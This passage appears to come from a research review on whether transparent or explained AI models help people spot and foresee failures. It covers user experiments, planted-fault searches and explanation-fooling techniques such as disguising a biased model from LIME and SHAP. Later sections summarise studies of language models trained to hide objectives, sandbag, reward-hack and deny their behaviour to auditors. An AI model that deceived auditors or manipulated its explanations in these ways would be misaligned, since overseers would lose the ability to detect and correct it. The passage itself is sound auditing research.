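An incident report shows that a system failed, but working out how often it fails also requires knowing how many times people used it. "Over a dozen" wrongful arrests could be a very high or a very low rate, depending on whether American police ran ten thousand face-matching searches or ten million, and no national count of searches exists. A campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, complained that British police do not log their use of face matching either, so a person could become a suspect without learning why. The lack of logs also makes it less reassuring that forces had reported no wrongful arrests. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match without arresting them, and the number may be large.

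Even when the number of uses is known, the error rate depends on what is counted as a use. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned about 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial of live cameras, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one mistake per 150,000 faces scanned, but it could be as many as one per 15 alerts if the only correct alerts were those that ended in an arrest. The first rate is relevant to someone walking past the camera, and the second to an officer deciding whether to stop a person it has flagged. A civil liberties group has disputed how the police calculated their error rate.

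Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Dillon could say that he had been 300 miles away, and the Austin buses had cameras. The same mistakes would go unrecorded if a suspect had no alibi or a city's buses had no cameras. Reports may also rise only because more people are looking for incidents.

The reports of these incidents also lack a comparison system. Police made wrongful arrests on the word of mistaken eyewitnesses long before they had face-matching software, and human drivers pass stopped school buses too. To judge whether the software makes things worse, one would need the older method's error rate on similar cases. Judging whether opacity is to blame would require comparing the black box's failures with those of a readable system doing the same job. The British laboratory could compare two products because it ran both on the same photographs, but each was a finished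 commercial system that it tested from the outside.

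## Experiments with people who rely on explanations or transparent models

Experiments can supply the comparison that incident reports lack. Researchers give two randomly chosen groups the same model, show only one group how it works, and see which group does better.

What counts as doing better depends on which of three abilities the researchers measure. Take a model that estimates apartment prices:

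- **Predicting an output** means guessing what price the model will give for a particular apartment.
- **Noticing an error** means seeing that a price it has given is far too high.
- **Foreseeing a class of failures** means saying in advance that it will overprice, for example, small apartments with many bathrooms.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who has memorised the model's formula can predict every price it gives and still trust all of them. Experiments seldom measure how well people anticipate failures, which is the ability that opacity is said to reduce.

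### Apartment prices with the workings shown or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments test the effect of showing people how a model works, but they are not evidence about deep learning, because the model predicted apartment prices with a linear regression, a weighted sum of each apartment's features.

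In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. For each version, one group saw the weights and another saw only the resulting prices. A fifth group had no model. The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so the four groups with a model received nearly identical advice.

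Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Copying the model would have improved participants' estimates on average, because it was more accurate than they were.

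The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, as much as it would add for nearly doubling the floor area. People who had seen the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who had not (p = 0.003). The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here people with a model made larger errors than people without one, and those who saw the weights made larger errors than those who did not. This evidence is weaker, because the groups did not differ significantly on the preregistered measure.

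New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers divided all the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The results were much the same.

### Why the visible weights got in the way

The researchers considered two explanations: the extra numbers may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, or people may have stuck too closely to a number they had already given. Those who saw the weights had just predicted the model's high price quite accurately, and that prediction was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People with the black box had predicted a lower price, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

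In another experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and ends at $1 million has moved halfway to the model's price, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the model's coefficients did not make people worse at correcting its prices for the unusual apartments. Perhaps they looked at each apartment more carefully because they had to price it themselves first.

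The last experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's price. Half the participants saw a message in red that pointed out an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated prices than people who saw the black box, so guessing the model's price first cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, participants corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear model and the black box disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.10), though a small one may remain.

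These results fit the idea that too much information was the problem. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a second program to flag unusual cases, as they suggest. Since that program would examine the inputs, it could work just as well alongside a black box.

Overall, transparency helped people predict the model's outputs but, in three of the four experiments, made them worse at noticing its errors. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task for a dollar or two. Professionals who use the same model every day might learn not to be distracted by the numbers.

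### Predicting a model from a heat map

Users of a deep network usually get a feature attribution instead of a formula. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct attributions help people predict what a model will do. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained random bumps and, somewhere among them, a peak if it belonged to class A or a valley if it belonged to class B. A heat map was meant to highlight the part of the line that the AI had used. In the most correct version, it covered the whole peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55%.

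Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of these predictions right.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average share predicted correctly | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 85% could be due to chance, but the drop to 70% was clear. At 70% and below, nobody predicted more than three-quarters of the answers. These heat maps still covered most of the right area, so a moderately wrong explanation was almost useless for this task.

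Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, and many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could say that the AI was using peaks and valleys. The other 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, or they may have learned to use the heat maps without understanding the AI. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the 55% heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole performed close to chance.

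The experiment measured only how well participants could predict outputs. It used a simulated AI that was never wrong, so participants had no errors to notice. In practice, users cannot check how accurate a heat map is, and the theorem on attributions gives them reason to doubt it.

### Clinicians given biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help professionals notice errors. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations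 and 231 received the predictions alone.

Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the prediction was based on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Adding explanations to the biased model raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, and the resulting 64% was still well below the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

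The explanations did reveal the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw a bright patch over bone could have concluded that the advice about the lungs was worthless, but evidently most did not. The researchers who spotted the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks were looking for them and could compare many images, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time and saw the biased model only three times.

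The study used the accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses to measure whether they noticed errors. It did not test whether they could describe the bias or say which patients it would affect.

Later work suggests that the same weakness occurs elsewhere. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

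Explanations in words do not necessarily do better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that they raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy considerably in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases with scans, answering in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of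 five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. The researchers also counted how often the radiologists' answers matched the AI's diagnosis, or the top of its list. They counted cases in which the AI's explanation was correct separately from cases in which it was not, which is why the results below are given as ranges.

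| Form of advice | AI was correct | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list of five diagnoses, which led radiologists to accept most of the wrong ones. The list may have looked complete and discouraged them from considering other diagnoses. But the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice than a diagnosis alone did.

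The advantage over a diagnosis alone may have come mostly from correct advice. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and radiologists followed it more often when it was right. Multiplying the two columns shows that radiologists received and followed a correct diagnosis in 73% to 75% of cases with the reasoning and in 61% to 68% without it. That difference could account for all 7.2 points. The advantage survived a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right, but it was not significant in the cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong. The figure for wrong advice with reasoning also rests on only four cases. The experiment therefore shows that a good explanation can improve decisions, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help people notice errors.

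*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports evidence from a much simpler task that explanations can help even when the AI is wrong. In the study, 4,302 laypeople decided whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw which words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". The data are from 2019, and the AI was a support vector machine, an older kind of model that is not a deep network.

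Explanations made the odds of a correct final answer about 1.5 times as high, after adjustment for whether the AI was right. They helped mainly with sentences that people without AI tended to get wrong. When the AI was right about such a sentence, people who saw only its prediction were correct 76.4% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people who also saw the explanation. Genc and colleagues report that explanations also helped people abandon a wrong first impression when the AI was wrong too.

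One of the report sentences reads "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear). Suppose the AI calls this sentence abnormal because of the word "erosion". A reader who is told this can see the words "no evidence of" and reject the prediction. A heat map on an X-ray is much harder to check in this way.

The result warrants caution because the researchers never observed anyone changing their mind. The first impressions came from a separate group who saw no AI, and the final answers were majority votes among at least three people. The paper is also inconsistent about when explanations help. According to its abstract, they were more effective when the model was confident, but its regression table shows a significant effect only when the model was not confident.

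A fact-checking study gives some support to the idea that explanations are safer when people can check them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and showed how it led to the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice. Earlier studies had found that general summaries of the AI's reasoning could mislead people. But avoiding extra reliance on wrong advice is a weaker benefit than helping people catch mistakes, and the effect of explanations also seems to depend on the task. In one of the tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people with language-model explanations recovered from the AI's errors least often, though the differences were not significant.

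### Explanations written by developers

Researchers usually design the explanations in such experiments with care, but in real products ordinary developers often design them. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied how well developers do this. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a software engineering course, most of whom had worked, interned or done research as data scientists. They were asked to explain a cheap device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to explain the device in general and explain a single result to the person concerned. The researchers then judged the explanations written for nurses and patients.

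They found four kinds of failure:

- In 88% of the explanations, readers would have needed to know about machine learning. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix", or highlighted parts of the eye without saying what the highlighting meant.
- In 66%, the developer described the model and neglected its use, for example by not telling patients what to do next.
- In 22% of those for patients, readers would have needed medical knowledge.
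- In 7% of those for patients and 12% of the general ones, even an expert could not have made sense of the explanation, or it was technically wrong. One participant printed the attribution scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers gave some participants a one-sentence policy on explanations and others a detailed list of requirements, but this made little difference. In the second, they enforced the detailed policy through grades. Participants met more of the formal requirements and paid more attention to how people would use the device, but the explanations remained just as hard for nurses and patients to understand.

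The policy also required text at an eighth-grade reading level, and only four of the explanations for patients passed. That test may be too strict. The researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A ten-word sentence with 15 syllables scores 6.0. Adding "diabetic retinopathy", which has nine syllables, raises the score to 12.7, so a developer could fail the test largely for naming the disease.

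No nurse or patient read the explanations, so the study did not directly measure any of the three abilities. The participants also had only about eight hours and no access to doctors or patients, whereas a company making a medical device would normally have access to both. The results are still relevant to foresight. In the first experiment, 21% of participants reported how accurate the model was for different ages, genders or degrees of severity. Developers could get these figures by testing outputs, and a nurse could use them to anticipate which patients the device is likely to get wrong. But some of these participants reported the figures without warning nurses to take extra care with those patients.

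Clearer writing may not be enough, because people also infer things that explanations do not show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when asked about something it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one feature as evidence of how important that feature was.

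Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat assistant that first tells users why an explanation cannot answer their question and then offers one that can. In a test with 316 people, the assistant made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation does not support. The study measured how well people understood explanations and did not test whether the assistant helped them notice or foresee the model's errors.

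### Foreseeing a whole class of failures

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that they designed the unusual apartments in their experiments by reading the model's weights. From these they could foresee that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms when nothing else changed, and they say this would have been harder to find with a black box. Half the participants saw the same weight but overlooked what it implied. This is only an anecdote about experts who had built the model and were looking for a weakness, but it suggests that a readable model may be more useful to someone who inspects it before release than to someone who uses it for repeated decisions.

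*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring foresight, in a pilot study with 42 people. The study used an interpretable model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from features such as the weather and the time of day. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see each contribution as a curve. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which produced implausible patterns such as more rentals in high winds.

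Participants studied the curves and practised on 16 examples, half of which the model predicted badly. After each one they saw the true number of rentals. They then made predictions for new examples without feedback and answered two sets of questions. On how the model behaved, they got 48% right, compared with 20% for guessing. They also had to pick, from six options, the range of a feature in which the model made large errors. Here they got 33% right, compared with 17% for guessing. If k is the share of answers they really knew and they guessed the rest at random, then

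k + (1 − k)/6 = 0.33

which gives a k of about 0.2. Even with a readable model, feedback and a warning that the model was imperfect, people could identify only about a fifth of its weak regions.

The participants' own predictions were nevertheless better than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals instead of 121. They may have corrected the model using common sense about cycling, without knowing where it was weak. Half of them could ask a chat assistant questions and the other half had written guidance, and the two groups did about equally well.

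Every participant saw the curves, so the pilot cannot show whether they learned about the weak regions from the curves or from the feedback. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group that uses a black-box model to the full study, which could separate the two effects.

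## Blind searches for faults planted in models

When researchers find a shortcut in a real model, they cannot tell how many others they missed. In a blind search, the experimenter plants a fault and can check whether the searcher finds it. The searcher, like a developer before release, does not know what is wrong with the model. Blind searches therefore come closer than other kinds of evidence to measuring how well developers can foresee faults.

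The difficulty of the search depends heavily on what the experimenter tells the searcher. A searcher who is told that an X-ray model may rely on a hospital's tag only has to check whether it does, while one who is told nothing has to think of the tag first. A fair test also needs some models without faults, because otherwise a searcher could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty.

### Tags, stripes and blur

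Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in networks that sorted hand X-rays by bone age, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds (*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category, such as children before puberty.

A network may ignore a cue in its training data, so the researchers checked that each one had really learned the shortcut. They took images without the cue that the network did not place in the chosen category, added the cue, and measured how many changed category:

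spurious score = images that move into the category / images tested

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older patients makes the network classify 180 of them as children before puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every category. This simple test of outputs can show whether a network is faulty, but only to someone who already knows the cue.

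They then tried three kinds of post-hoc explanation. The first, feature attribution, produced heat maps. The second, TCAV, measured how much the output depended on a concept the user had chosen. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

The researchers graded the heat maps by comparing them with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps from faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they highlighted the tag. But maps from sound networks, whose predictions did not depend on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog photographs, the range for sound networks (0.73 to 0.81) fell within the range for faulty ones (0.71 to 0.88). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. For the blurred background,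 the heat maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew to look for that cue.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

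| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV tests only the concepts its user names, so it makes sense that the warning mattered.

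Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. This seems slightly too harsh. With heat maps or TCAV, the faulty model's median rating was 3 instead of 4, while the sound model's stayed at 4. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer with a deadline might well release a model with that rating. The influential training images made people doubt the sound model as much as the faulty one.

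### Information that people cannot use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether explanations contain any information about an unknown shortcut, even if people fail to notice it, and replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones on simple images. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell whether explanations from the remaining 60 came from faulty or sound networks, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

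On pictures of plain shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with extracted concepts. Influential training images also worked fairly well (71% to 86%) on pictures that had no cue and came from other categories. A developer who has never seen the cue is likely to look at pictures like these.

The explanations evidently contained traces of the fault. But the classifier learned from 70 networks that the researchers had labelled as having exactly this fault. Developers don't have such a set of networks, and anyone who could produce one would already know about the shortcut. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on some faults could recognise others, but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each cue.

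### Explanations made to mislead

In these experiments nobody was trying to hide the fault from the explanation method. A dishonest developer might. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to disguise a biased model from two popular attribution methods. Both SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, alter a person's record many times and observe how the output changes. Many of the altered records look odd, like a teenager with thirty years of work experience. A classifier can learn to recognise them, and the developer can then build a model with two faces:

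- If the record looks real, use the biased model.
- If the record looks altered, use a harmless model.

The researchers tried this on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, using a biased model that rated all Black defendants, and only them, as high risk. After they disguised the model, LIME identified a harmless feature as the main reason for the rating of every test defendant, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME still matched the biased model's ratings on every real record, and the version built to fool SHAP matched them on 91%.

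Access to the weights does not prevent this kind of deception. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fooled methods that compute heat maps from a network's internals. They trained an existing network a little further with an extra term in its objective function:

total error = classification error + λ × distance between the heat map and the map the developer wants

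The number λ sets how much the explanation's appearance matters in the extra training. A network that predicted people's income had relied heavily on race and sex. After the extra training, its accuracy was essentially the same, but its explanation no longer showed race or sex. In image networks, the researchers could make the heat map for an elephant highlight a fire engine elsewhere in the picture, with a loss of only about 2% in accuracy. Networks trained to fool one explanation method often fooled others too.

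A regulator could detect the bias without the original model or its training data, although Heo and colleagues say there would be no way to do so. Unlike the backdoors that no efficient test can find, these disguises leave the model's decisions on real cases almost unchanged, so the regulator could ignore the explanation and compare the decisions by race. In the Florida example, even a small sample of real records would expose the bias. The regulator would need to suspect race, as nearly every regulator would.

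### An auditor that only asks questions

If explanations can mislead, it helps to know how much an auditor can find from outputs alone. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict stroke patients' outcomes using data from a trial of 19,435 patients. They then made 24 faulty copies, each with one planted flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure.

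OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but not the models themselves. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of faulty models, and listed it first among the problems in 68 of those 69. It missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors, in all three attempts.

It also raised many false alarms, reporting at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. The researchers checked the first problem on each of these lists against the model, and in 11 cases they could not find it at all. A hospital that didn't know whether its model was faulty could not rely on the first problem listed, but it could check each one with a few more queries, without the weights or any patient outcomes.

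The instructions for this search named the three kinds of flaw that the researchers had planted, so the search was blind only to where the flaw was. A short program written to look for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Developers most need to know what a language model would find without such a hint, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show this.

They also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks. This barely improved its description of how the networks behaved. The description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs with the weights, and 94.7% with questions alone. Neither network had a planted fault, so the comparison does not show whether the weights would help the auditor find one.

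### Hidden behaviour in language models

A fault can be harder to find in a language model than in a stroke model, because a language model can respond to almost any text in almost any way, and training can teach it to deny the behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, gave four teams different kinds of access to it and asked them to find out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from looking inside the model, reading its training data or the teams' skill.

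Other faults have proved harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blinded team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities in tests. It classified only one of the five correctly, or two once it could train the models.

A contest between human teams is expensive, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the searcher. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024. The behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations or through documents describing it, and used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

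The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model as an ordinary user would, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
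| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already fixed | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked from the model's outputs, but they require more control over its input than most commercial services allow. The honesty tool did harm because it often made the model report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

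The other internal tools did better. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

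### Seeing inside or recovering the training data

How a model had learned its behaviour mattered more than whether the agent could see inside it. For models that had learned from documents, giving them plain text to continue worked 87% of the time with the milder training against confession and 83% with the stronger. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

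The successful tools probably worked because they recovered traces of the training data. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour may write something similar when it has to continue a text. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by itself, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the agent find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training. None of the internal tools helped find it.

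The internal tools may have benefited from the same thing. According to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves concepts in its internal activity that appear nowhere in the prompt, so a searcher can often succeed just by looking for whatever seems out of place. For example, one model was biased against the regulation of AI. Sparse autoencoders showed features connected with regulation and criticism of government, and with them the agent discovered the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With two of the tools that used only outputs, it did so in 15 of 16.

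The gains in *AuditBench* therefore seem to come more from leaked training data than from understanding how the models worked. No tool gave the agent direct access to the training data, so the comparison does not show how well the agent would do by reading it, which a developer could do but an outside auditor usually could not.

Even when a tool revealed something relevant, the agent often failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The clinicians who saw a heat map highlight bone in a lung X-ray had a similar difficulty. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the evidence. Barez and colleagues describe getting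 clear gains from internal tools as an open challenge for such agents.

The features can also be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that language models usually both write and grade the descriptions of these features, with no ground truth to check against.

The success rates in *AuditBench* do not measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find one. It also had ten guesses per run, which made success easier. In real use, a developer would not know whether there was anything to find, and checking nine wrong guesses could waste a lot of work.

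### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones if they leave such obvious traces. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another AI investigate anything unexpected by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed.

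In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. It said the range was 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model got the range wrong in only 1 of 30 attempts.

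The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test whether internal tools help with prediction. An AI agent saw the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. None of these tools improved its predictions compared with reading the exchange alone. This held for both models in the main test and for agents from three different companies.

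The tools' output usually included the relevant ideas but almost never the link between them. For the programming error, those ideas would be the names of the inputs and the range. In a check of the tool that uses ordinary language, its descriptions gave the cause explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is stronger evidence against the tools than the results with planted behaviour, because the faults were natural and varied. But the agents could only read the internal activity, since altering it would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done under that rule. The researchers also kept only behaviour with a clear cause that an edit could reveal. Internal tools may be more useful where no such edit exists, such as when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention this in its answer.

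### Prediction as the standard

Lee and colleagues argue that interpreting a model should count as evaluation only if the claims it produces are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism turns up in other runs and on other data, and predictive if it identifies failures before anyone has seen them.

They illustrate the last standard by supposing that nobody has ever thought of gender bias in machine translation. A researcher examines a translation model and finds that its internal representations of profession and gender are entangled. The researcher predicts from this that the model will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, then writes some and checks the translations. This can work even if the data contain no female doctors.

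This is a much harder standard than the one Karvonen and colleagues applied. Their agents received a possible cause and only had to judge whether it was the right one, whereas Lee and colleagues want the interpretation itself to suggest where to look. They rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards. Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model weights each word when processing another, failed all three. Linear probes did best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders got a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but failed on reproducibility, because the features they find depend on their training data. Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgment, not on an experiment.

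The standard seems right for the claim that opacity makes faults harder to anticipate, because an explanation that only fits known failures cannot help people anticipate new ones. It is demanding, but the work on factory inspection models came close to meeting it, because the explanations there led to a correct prediction. One correct prediction does not show how often such predictions are wrong, though. To find out, researchers would have to record predictions for many models, including some sound ones, before running any tests, and count how many came true.

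## How interpretable hybrid designs work

People who examine a finished black box often miss its faults, so some researchers prefer not to use one where mistakes could do serious harm. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for this view. The essay appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year and deals mostly with criminal justice and medicine.

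### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt it in every case. This argument works well against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but less well against narrower ones. For example, the slope of a model's output can exactly describe the effect of a tiny change in its input.

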